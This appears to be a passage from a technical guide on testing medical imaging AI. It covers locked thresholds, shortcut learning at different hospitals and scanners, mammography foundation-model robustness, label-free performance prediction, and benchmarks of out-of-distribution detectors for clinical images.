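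Keeping the threshold locked matters most when scores shift. In the earlier example of the X-ray machine that halved every score, a device with its threshold at 0.5 missed every pneumothorax. If the tester moves the threshold to 0.25 after seeing the new scores, the device works as well as before and the results no longer show the failure. Both results are correct, but only the locked test shows how the device performs as delivered. The re-tuned test shows how it could perform after someone collects and labels local images and chooses a new threshold. A hospital that plans to do this should choose the threshold on one batch of local images and test it on another, because a threshold fitted to the test images will make the device look slightly better than it is.

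These tests need many patients. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital would have to examine about 14,000 consecutive patients to find them. Testers can reduce that number by adding positive cases. This is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but the share of alarms that are correct will then differ from the share in the clinic.

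### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they knew of no earlier study that had tested radiology neural networks on images from other hospitals. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

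They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. They used the Indiana images only as an external test of pneumonia detection. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
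| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the model trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with only 0.733 and 0.805 at the two hospitals separately. The pooled figure is higher because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in nearly three quarters of the pooled pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image ranks all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

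A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

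Developing a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network also correctly separated all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set from Mount Sinai into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. The researchers discovered only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the PACS stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the make of the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

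To test whether differences in prevalence caused the inflated result, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
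| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Internal results improved as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, but results in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that internal test results can be badly inflated, but weaker evidence that the imbalance made the models worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the balanced model's AUROC runs from 0.645 to 0.819 and overlaps with that of every other model. In the original comparison, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana, although it could use the shortcut. The small number of cases also limits the study's main finding that internal performance was significantly better than external performance in three of five comparisons. The other two both involved Indiana, where a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

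To simulate a screening task, Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set to give 95% sensitivity instead of locking it, so the losses appear in the specificity. The Mount Sinai model's specificity was 43.2% at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9.0% in Indiana. Keeping the same threshold across sites would probably have caused different problems, because the relation between scores and actual risk varied widely between sites. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risk rises in step with the actual frequency of disease, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

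Higher prevalence also produced a misleading improvement. When the NIH model was tested at Mount Sinai, its AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, but the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 1.5% to 40.1% because pneumonia was more common there. A hospital that judged the model by its share of correct alarms would have wrongly concluded that it had become better at detecting pneumonia.

### COVID-19 and the shortcuts that survive a move

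Early in the pandemic, many groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argued that the way developers had assembled their training images was nearly ideal for teaching models shortcuts. Many had taken COVID-19 images from one source and comparison images from another. In Zech and colleagues' data, a model that recognised only the hospital could reach an AUROC of 0.861. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model that recognises only the source can reach 1.0 on internal tests without learning anything about the lungs.

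DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on X-rays from new datasets, and performance dropped. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they then looked for the cause by making saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model), transforming images with generative methods, and editing images by hand. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the three researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington, also lists patient positioning among the shortcuts in its account of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

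Editing an image is a more convincing check than a saliency map, which only suggests which parts of the image a model uses. If erasing an arrow changes the diagnosis, the model was relying on the arrow. Testers can also use this method on a commercial device whose parameters are secret, because they need only the device's outputs.

DeGrave and colleagues also concluded that testing on external data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. Patient positioning is a plausible example, since very ill patients are X-rayed lying down almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues had made a similar point about portable X-ray machines and the chest drains that reveal a treated pneumothorax. A model that relies on such signs could pass an external validation and still be of little use to a doctor who needs to find the disease before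 anyone has treated it. Testers therefore need to include patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as untreated patients with a pneumothorax and healthy people X-rayed lying down.

There is little sign that these COVID-19 models harmed patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but did not report whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

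Later researchers tried to find shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models called "detectives", each of which detects one shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method finds only shortcuts for which someone has built a detective, so a dataset that passes could still contain others, such as text markers that give away the diagnosis.

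*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents free software that checks large collections of chest radiographs and suggests which images a person should review. The paper describes shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and states that more data does not necessarily help.

### Signatures of individual machines

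Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai that machines from different manufacturers leave different traces in images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) showed that machines of the same model can also leave different traces. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, which can be used to map properties such as blood oxygen. The four machines in the study differed in sensor noise, laser energy, broken sensors and the membrane on the probe.

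Two of the machines had imaged the calves of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease. Bender and colleagues applied five corrections to remove the differences they had found, including filling in for broken sensors and aligning the depth of the skin. The visible artefacts mostly disappeared, but a network still identified which machine had produced an image with an AUROC of 1.0. From only a patch of tissue 3 mm square, it achieved an AUROC of 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

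The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease and varied the correlation φ between the disease and the machine used for the scan. This correlation is 0 if the disease is equally common on both machines, and 1 or −1 if one machine scanned only ill people and the other only healthy people. If half of the people are ill and each machine scans half of the group, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people scanned on one machine are ill and 25% on the other.

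A network trained with a correlation of this strength did well when the imbalance in the test images was as strong or stronger. As the imbalance weakened or reversed, its AUROC fell steadily, and it tended to classify images from one machine as diseased and those from the other as healthy. A network trained on balanced data stayed stable. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, which in the same example means 62.5% against 37.5%, a difference that could easily arise if two clinics recruit different patients. At a correlation of 1, the predictions depended on the machine alone.

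Real collections can be just as unbalanced. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, the correlation between hospital and pneumonia is about 0.49. COVID-19 collections that took sick and healthy patients from separate sources came close to a correlation of 1, which Bender and colleagues describe as a boundary case rather than a typical clinical scenario.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the two machines were slightly different versions of the same product, so some of the signature may come from that difference. The images also came from three clinical studies, and the network may have picked up differences in the people or in how staff held the probe. Scanning the same volunteers on both machines would separate these possibilities. The disease was also hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, so the network was more likely to use the easily recognised machine as a shortcut than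 it would be for a simpler diagnosis.

Studies should therefore recruit ill and healthy people in equal proportions on every machine. Using only one machine does not avoid the problem if a clinic scans all the patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later, because sensors degrade and software changes in the meantime. Patient characteristics can also act as shortcuts. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) linked shortcuts in photoacoustic models to sex bias, though in the 2026 data the machine affected the images much more than the patient's sex did.

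### Mammography models on unfamiliar datasets

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and adaptable to many tasks. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared 15 of these models in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*. They used each model as a frozen "backbone" that turns a mammogram into a list of numbers, and trained only a simple linear classifier on those numbers. For each of three tasks, they trained the classifier on one source dataset and tested it on datasets from elsewhere. The benchmark has 3 source datasets and 12 OOD datasets, all public, which together cover 12 countries or regions.

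The tasks were grading breast density, predicting the BI-RADS category (radiologists' scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks) and detecting cancer. The rank correlation in the table compares the ranking of the 15 models on the source dataset with their ranking on other datasets. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Source of training data | Mean change in AUROC elsewhere | Rank correlation | Best AUROC elsewhere |
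|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS | Vietnam | −0.092 | 0.89 | 0.688 (Mammo-FM) |
| Density | US | −0.092 | 0.76 | 0.865 (MaMA) |
| Cancer | Australia | +0.017 | 0.61 | 0.718 (MaMA) |

For BI-RADS, the model that scored best on the source data would usually have been a good choice for other sites too, although every model's score should be expected to drop. For cancer, the source ranking was much less reliable for choosing a model for other sites.

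The slight improvement in cancer detection does not mean that the models work better abroad. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the datasets define cancer differently. In the Vietnamese data, for example, exams in BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 counted as negative and those in category 5 as positive. Leaving out the doubtful cases in between probably makes the task easier. Some datasets come from screening, while others contain far more cancer than any screening clinic would see. Cancer made up 2.7% of the exams in the British dataset and 74% in the Chinese one. The Australian baseline is also uncertain because the test included only 44 exams with cancer. With so few, an AUROC around 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, several times the reported gain.

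Training on mammograms did not guarantee robustness. DINOv3, which was trained on everyday images, had an AUROC of 0.635 for BI-RADS, 0.848 for density and 0.677 for cancer on the unfamiliar datasets. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on a large American mammography collection, its AUROC rose slightly to 0.853 for density but fell to 0.601 for BI-RADS and 0.626 for cancer. The two strongest models overall, Mammo-FM and MaMA, were trained on mammograms paired with text.

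Averages over datasets can also mislead a buyer. Mammo-FM's lead over MaMA on BI-RADS came from two unusual datasets, one of scanned film and one of mammograms taken with a contrast agent. The two models performed similarly on the other three datasets, so a clinic with ordinary digital equipment would have little reason to prefer Mammo-FM for this task.

Foundation models may also have been trained on the public images used to test them. Nguyen and colleagues excluded part of one dataset because it overlapped with another, but several backbones had still been trained on collections that the benchmark used for testing. The researchers expect this to have only a small effect. The benchmark evaluates the backbones with a deliberately simple classifier and reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show how a finished product would perform at a locked threshold.

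### What a drop in performance cannot show

Suppose a pneumothorax model detects 95% of large collapses and 60% of small ones at every hospital. Its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of cases are large, and 74% at one where 40% are large. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the mix of large and small collapses, not from a change in scanners or in how well the model detects either size.

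Labels can have the same effect. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 definite pneumonias. A second hospital has the same 100 patients but also counts 50 vague reports of "possible pneumonia" as positive, and the model flags 15 of these. Its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% (105/150).

In the study by Zech and colleagues, the hospitals differed in both patients and labels. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana images came from outpatients. The Mount Sinai labeling rule also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, which was looser than the rule at the other two sites. The drop in performance between Mount Sinai and NIH therefore cannot be attributed to any one of scanners, patients or labels. Problems with the data or model also do not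 always cause a drop. Zech and colleagues note that a model can do better on external data, for example if the labels from its original hospital are noisy and the external dataset contains only clear cases chosen by a doctor.

Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on images from one institution, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. The disease, its treatment and the mix of patients may all have changed over that time. The researchers retrained and fine-tuned the model on the second set. They also divided the original training data in 200 different ways, which helps to show how much of such a gap could be due to a lucky split.

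To find the cause of the gap, a tester has to hold the other factors constant. If the same radiologists relabel a sample from both hospitals by one written rule and the gap closes, the labels caused it. Comparing only patients with similar severity removes much of the difference in case mix. To isolate the scanner's effect, a hospital can image the same people on both machines, or use a phantom where a second X-ray or CT scan would expose patients to unnecessary radiation. Because a phantom has no disease, it can show whether the images differ but not whether the model will miss a disease. Resampling, as in Zech and colleagues' five groups, isolates the effect of unequal prevalence and requires no new images.

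A hospital deciding whether to buy a device may not need to know why the device performs poorly. If sensitivity is too low on the hospital's own patients, measured against labels the hospital trusts, the device is unsuitable whatever the reason. The cause matters when someone has to decide whether to adjust the scanner, move the threshold or retrain the model.

### Predicting performance without labels

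Labelling local images takes expert time, so researchers have tried to predict a model's performance from unlabelled images. One simple method uses the model's confidence. If a model is right on 90% of images from its original hospital, the tester finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If only 75% of images from the new hospital exceed that level, the method predicts an accuracy of 75% there. The prediction fails when the model is confidently wrong, which can happen when it relies on a shortcut.

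*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this and nine other methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared the predicted order of the models with the true order. The average rank correlation was 0.746 on small everyday photographs with simulated corruption, but only 0.185 on Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals. A method based on agreement between models reached 0.991 on the corrupted photographs but −0.637 on the slides, so it tended to rank worse models higher there. Good results on simulated corruption are therefore a poor reason to trust such a method on slides from another laboratory.

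On the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, the average was −0.248. This test used a different patient group rather than another hospital. The models had to recognise illness in women, in a collection where sex and race are misleadingly linked to the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods fail on such groups because the models are overconfident about them. But one method, which measures how well a network separates the classes internally, reached 0.747 on the slides and 0.782 on the X-rays. This could be luck, given that there were ten methods and only two medical datasets, and the same method did badly on several other datasets.

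Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, tried a different approach to choosing between six foundation models for detecting pneumonia. They assumed a hospital with labelled X-rays from elsewhere but none of its own. The method works in steps:

- Sort the hospital's unlabelled X-rays by the model's score and divide them into groups.
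- Pretend that everyone in a group is healthy, add X-rays from elsewhere with confirmed pneumonia, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart.
- Pretend instead that everyone in the group has pneumonia, add confirmed healthy X-rays, and train another small classifier.
- Test both classifiers on labelled X-rays from elsewhere that they have not seen.

If nearly everyone in the group is healthy, the classifier trained on that assumption should perform much better than the one trained on the assumption that they are ill, but neither should have much of an advantage if the group is mixed. A good model sorts patients into groups that are mostly healthy or mostly ill, so large differences in performance between the two classifiers suggest that the model works at the new hospital.

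The researchers tested the method with labelled data from each of three collections, using a fourth, PadChest, as the new hospital. When they had trained a small classifier on top of each foundation model, the method's ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking in all three cases, which means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Ranking the models by their AUROC on the labelled data gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the method did better than this simpler approach in one case, equally well in another and worse in the third.

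Its advantage appeared when labelled test images were scarce. With 100 images from the NIH collection, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the simple ranking. However, Larrea and colleagues reduced only the number of test images. They kept the full set of labelled training images, about 30,000 for the largest collection, so the experiment does not reproduce the situation of a hospital with few labels overall.

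The researchers also sampled the PadChest images to match the proportion of pneumonia in the labelled data. This was an experimental control, and they say the method doesn't require it. But it removed the prevalence shift, which a hospital without labels could not do. The study covers one disease and one target collection. Even if the method ranked the six models perfectly, a hospital would still need labelled local images to find out whether the best one misses too many pneumonias at the hospital's threshold.

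## Tests of detectors for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to stop a model from giving a confident answer about an image it was not designed to read. The detector scores how unfamiliar each incoming image is. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the image from the model or sends it to a person with a warning. Detectors of adversarial attacks use thresholds in the same way but look for deliberate changes. An external test does not screen individual images, but measures how a model performs on another hospital's images as a group.

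A detector can be a separate program that examines the file before the model does. More often, it uses numbers that the network already computes. Researchers call this second kind post-hoc because developers can add it to a trained network without retraining. A hospital can rarely add a post-hoc detector to a product it has bought, because most devices output only a final score.

### Four common scores

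When a network processes an X-ray, its second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the image. The last layer turns the features into one raw output, or logit, for each possible answer. With n answers and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of answer k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The simplest score is the maximum class probability, which is the highest probability the model assigns to any class. If it is low, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar. The score's weakness is that the probabilities always add up to 1, so a model trained to recognize only "pneumothorax" and "no finding" must split the total probability between them even when the image shows a knee.

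The energy score also takes the size of the logits into account:

energy = −log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) )

Suppose a chest X-ray produces logits of 10 and 8, and a knee X-ray produces 2 and 0. The maximum class probability is 88% for both because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energies are −10.1 and −2.1, and the higher energy marks the knee X-ray as unfamiliar. The energy score works only if familiar images produce larger logits.

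The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and asks how far the image's features, v, lie from those of the training images:

distance = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (v − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by Σ scales each difference by the normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a difference of 5 adds 0.25 to the distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

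A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th closest stored set. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average. If the pneumothorax images form two groups, one taken at the bedside and one with the patient standing, an image halfway between the groups is close to the average but may be far from every training image.

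### Measuring detection

The tester runs the detector on a familiar set, usually held-out images from the original source, and on an unfamiliar set. AUROC here measures how well the detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, rather than ill patients from healthy ones. Most studies also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class is called positive, so a hospital needs to know which definition a vendor is using. If familiar images are positive, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If unfamiliar images are positive, it is the share of familiar images the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

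The result also depends on which unfamiliar images the test uses. A detector can easily recognise that a knee X-ray doesn't belong in a chest model. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that separating retinal photographs from other images may also be relatively straightforward, because specialised devices take medical images under standard conditions. It is much harder to recognise a chest X-ray as unfamiliar when it comes from a new machine or shows a rare lesion.

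In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), the best AUROC was above 0.999 for tissue slides in the "very far" group, which had a different kind of stain, but 0.937 for one collection of uterine cancer slides in the "far" group. Unfamiliar everyday photographs can also be hard to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues collected 655 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Every combination of classifier and detector they tested had an FPR95 of at least 51%.

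### A medical benchmark

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. For the slides, they trained a network to recognise dividing cells in one type of tumour scanned on one machine. They tested the detectors on the same tumour type scanned on other machines, on other tumour types, and on cell samples from different medical applications with different stains. The table gives the AUROC.

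| Score | Other scanners | Other tumours | Other applications and stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.534 | 0.559 | 0.809 |
| Energy | 0.545 | 0.569 | 0.845 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.580 | 0.616 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis, second-to-last layer | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.992 | 0.918 | 1.000 |

The first four scores work reasonably well on the easy test but are not much better than chance on the hard ones. The detector in the last row does better on the hard tests, but most of the other tumours also came from different scanners. For two tumour types imaged with the same equipment at the same institution as the training data, its AUROC was only 0.715 and 0.738. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that this detector relies heavily on changes in image appearance, which the early layers of a network detect as differences in edges and colours. It may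 therefore detect a new scanner but miss a new disease. It also had an advantage, because its developers' method uses examples of unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer.

Gutbrod and colleagues define FPR95 as the error rate when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. However, their figures for the individual slide collections are all multiples of 1/251, and the test set had 251 familiar images. The figures therefore appear to be false-alarm rates on familiar images when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. If so, catching 95% of the cells from the first of those two tumour types would mean flagging 84% of familiar cells.

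Detectors based on confidence sometimes performed worse than chance. In the surgical videos, the network's average probability when it identified a grasper was 79% in familiar frames and 94% in unfamiliar frames, which showed robotic instruments in operations on pigs. The confidence-based detectors' average AUROC on the unfamiliar frames was 0.337, so given one frame of each kind, they usually rated the unfamiliar one as more familiar. *CURE-OOD* (2026) describes a similar reversal in models that predict survival, where scans taken with unfamiliar exposure settings tended to produce larger logits.

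### Training a detector on known outliers

A developer who can predict which unsuitable images a model will receive can train the detector on examples of them. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) did this for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. They targeted scans that the PACS sends to the wrong model and scans of chest diseases that resemble tumours.

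The RF-Deep detector cuts out four blocks around the areas the model marks as tumour and extracts features from each block. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then estimates whether the scan is unfamiliar. Training the detector can take as few as 40 labelled scans, half of them unfamiliar. The study used 2,232 scans, including 140 familiar lung cancer scans for testing. Two of the unfamiliar collections, COVID-19 and breast cancer, were not used in training. The table gives the AUROC.

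| Unfamiliar scans | Maximum class probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.958 |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 negative | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.845 | 0.933 |
| Kidney cancer | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| COVID-19 (not used in training) | 0.894 | 0.895 | 0.712 | 0.947 |
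| Breast cancer (not used in training) | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.973 |

The first four rows favour RF-Deep because it was trained on scans from those collections and the other three scores were not. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and RF-Deep still did best in them, though its lead on breast cancer is well within the margin of error. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan define FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar scans mistaken for familiar ones at 95% sensitivity. RF-Deep's FPR95 was 15.2% for pulmonary embolism and 0.1% for kidney cancer.

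Small lesions were a serious weakness. When the model had outlined only a small area, the version of RF-Deep recommended for general use misclassified 69% of the pulmonary embolism scans and 9 of 13 breast cancer scans. The detector may also partly recognise which collection a scan came from, as Zech and colleagues' network recognised hospitals. Good results on two new collections make this less likely but do not rule it out, because those scans also came from other sources.

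### Adding text to the comparison

*DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores for images from inside the digestive tract. One branch of the detector compares the image with short descriptions such as "a photo of normal" followed by the name of a body part. The other computes a Mahalanobis distance from the image alone. The detector puts both scores on a common scale, weights the second, and adds them.

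The researchers used two public collections of 8,000 images each. Familiar images were the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted. These are the results with a vision transformer as the image network:

| Score | Kvasir-v2, AUROC | Kvasir-v2, FPR95 | GastroVision, AUROC | GastroVision, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.871 | 40.2% | 0.700 | 90.7% |
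| Energy | 0.858 | 44.0% | 0.754 | 83.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.945 | 21.9% | 0.757 | 81.4% |
| Both branches (DBMF) | 0.946 | 18.4% | 0.858 | 51.9% |

On Kvasir-v2, the text adds almost nothing to the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score. The gain on GastroVision is large, but the detector still accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images. Yue and colleagues took the results for the older scores from an earlier paper and did not rerun them.

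"Unfamiliar" has an unusual meaning in this study. The familiar images show normal findings and anatomy, and the unfamiliar ones mostly show disease or treatment, such as the removal of a polyp, so the detector is closer to a screening test for abnormality. A model that detects polyps must accept images of them, so these figures don't show how well the detector would protect a hospital using such a model.

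### A day of alerts

Unfamiliar images are rare in most clinics, which limits how useful even a good detector can be. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day, 1% of them unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar scans but raises false alarms on 20% of the familiar ones.

- Of the 10 unfamiliar scans, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 990 familiar scans, it flags 198.

Staff get about 208 alerts a day, and fewer than 10 of them (less than 5%) are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

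With the other convention, the threshold accepts 95% of familiar scans, so any detector raises about 50 false alarms a day. A detector with an FPR95 of 51.9%, like DBMF on GastroVision, would also correctly flag about five unfamiliar scans and miss the other five.

A hospital can reduce false alarms by using the detector only to catch gross errors, such as scans of the wrong body part. If the detector flags all of these and only 0.1% of familiar scans, a hospital with about 1,000 familiar scans a day will get about one false alarm a day. However, the detector will miss most of the subtle cases.

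### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that, for safety, detectors should identify inputs the model gets wrong rather than inputs that are unfamiliar. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and propose judging detectors by how well they reject everything outside it. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject unfamiliar images that the model gets right and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong.

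They also object that no exact point separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so any cutoff for "out of distribution" is a matter of choice. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%.

To see how much the distinction matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 tests with non-medical images. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network was not trained on, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were degraded or adversarial.

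In a clinic the share would probably be far larger, because most scans are familiar. If the model is wrong on 10% of the 990 familiar scans in the same set of 1,000, and on half of the 10 unfamiliar ones, it makes 99 errors on familiar scans and 5 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags only the 10 unfamiliar scans, so it catches 5 of the 104 errors, and its other 5 alerts are on scans the model got right.

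An alternative is to predict errors directly. Many of the scores used to detect unfamiliar images can also do this, but the best score for one task is often not the best for the other. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared these scores on everyday images. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the type of network and on how much the images differed from familiar ones. They cite a similar split in medicine. In one benchmark, no score beat maximum class probability across all sources of failure, while in OpenMIBOOD, scores based on features did best.

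A familiar kind of X-ray with a faint lung edge may get a probability near 50%, which is a useful warning, even though its features look ordinary. A knee X-ray may have strange features and still get a probability of 99%. A device could reasonably use both a probability score and a feature score, but the tester would have to count the false alarms from the two together.

A detector that works well with one network may not work well with another. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.840 for the energy score with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 0.594 with a newer convolutional network trained on the same images. If a vendor replaces the network in an update, the detector needs retesting even if its code has not changed.

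### Images to refuse whatever the answer

Predicting a model's errors is not enough to catch every image that should be rejected. If a knee X-ray reaches the pneumothorax model and the model reports no pneumothorax, the answer is technically correct, so accepting the image counts as a success for an error predictor. The file should still be rejected, because the patient's chest X-ray may be unread.

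In other cases, the correct answer is not among the model's options. A skin model that can only choose between "melanoma" and "harmless mole" will be wrong about any other cancer. Guérin and colleagues therefore accept this exception. For such images, detecting unfamiliarity is the same as detecting errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) separates checking whether an image belongs to the conditions an aircraft landing system was designed for from checking whether the system's output looks abnormal. It adds a third check, on whether the network has found the features it normally relies on, because an image can look valid and produce a confident output without them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about landing systems, repeats Guérin and colleagues' conclusion that unfamiliarity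 is at best a rough proxy for error.

A hospital can use one set of labelled images to test whether a detector rejects images outside the device's intended use and whether it catches the model's errors, provided that the set includes some images the device should refuse. The tester writes down the limits of intended use in advance, such as body part, view and patient age, and counts how many images outside them the device accepts. Software can reject some of these images without a neural network, because the DICOM header often gives the body part and the patient's age, though the header can be wrong. For images within the limits, the tester measures what share of the model's errors the detector catches when it may withhold, say, 2% of scans. At 1,000 scans a day, someone would have to read 20 scans without the model's help.

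## Tests built from rare and difficult clinical situations

A test shows how a device handles an unusual case, such as a child's X-ray, only if it includes one. Testers therefore write an edge-case catalogue, which lists rare and difficult clinical situations and the behaviour they expect from the device in each. The catalogue covers the whole device, so testers assess its refusals and warnings as well as the model's score.

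### Writing the catalogue

Test design starts with the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, for which patients and on which images. Suppose our pneumothorax device is intended to flag suspected cases on frontal chest X-rays of adults so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Each part of this statement suggests situations to test, such as children, non-frontal views, and conditions that look like a pneumothorax.

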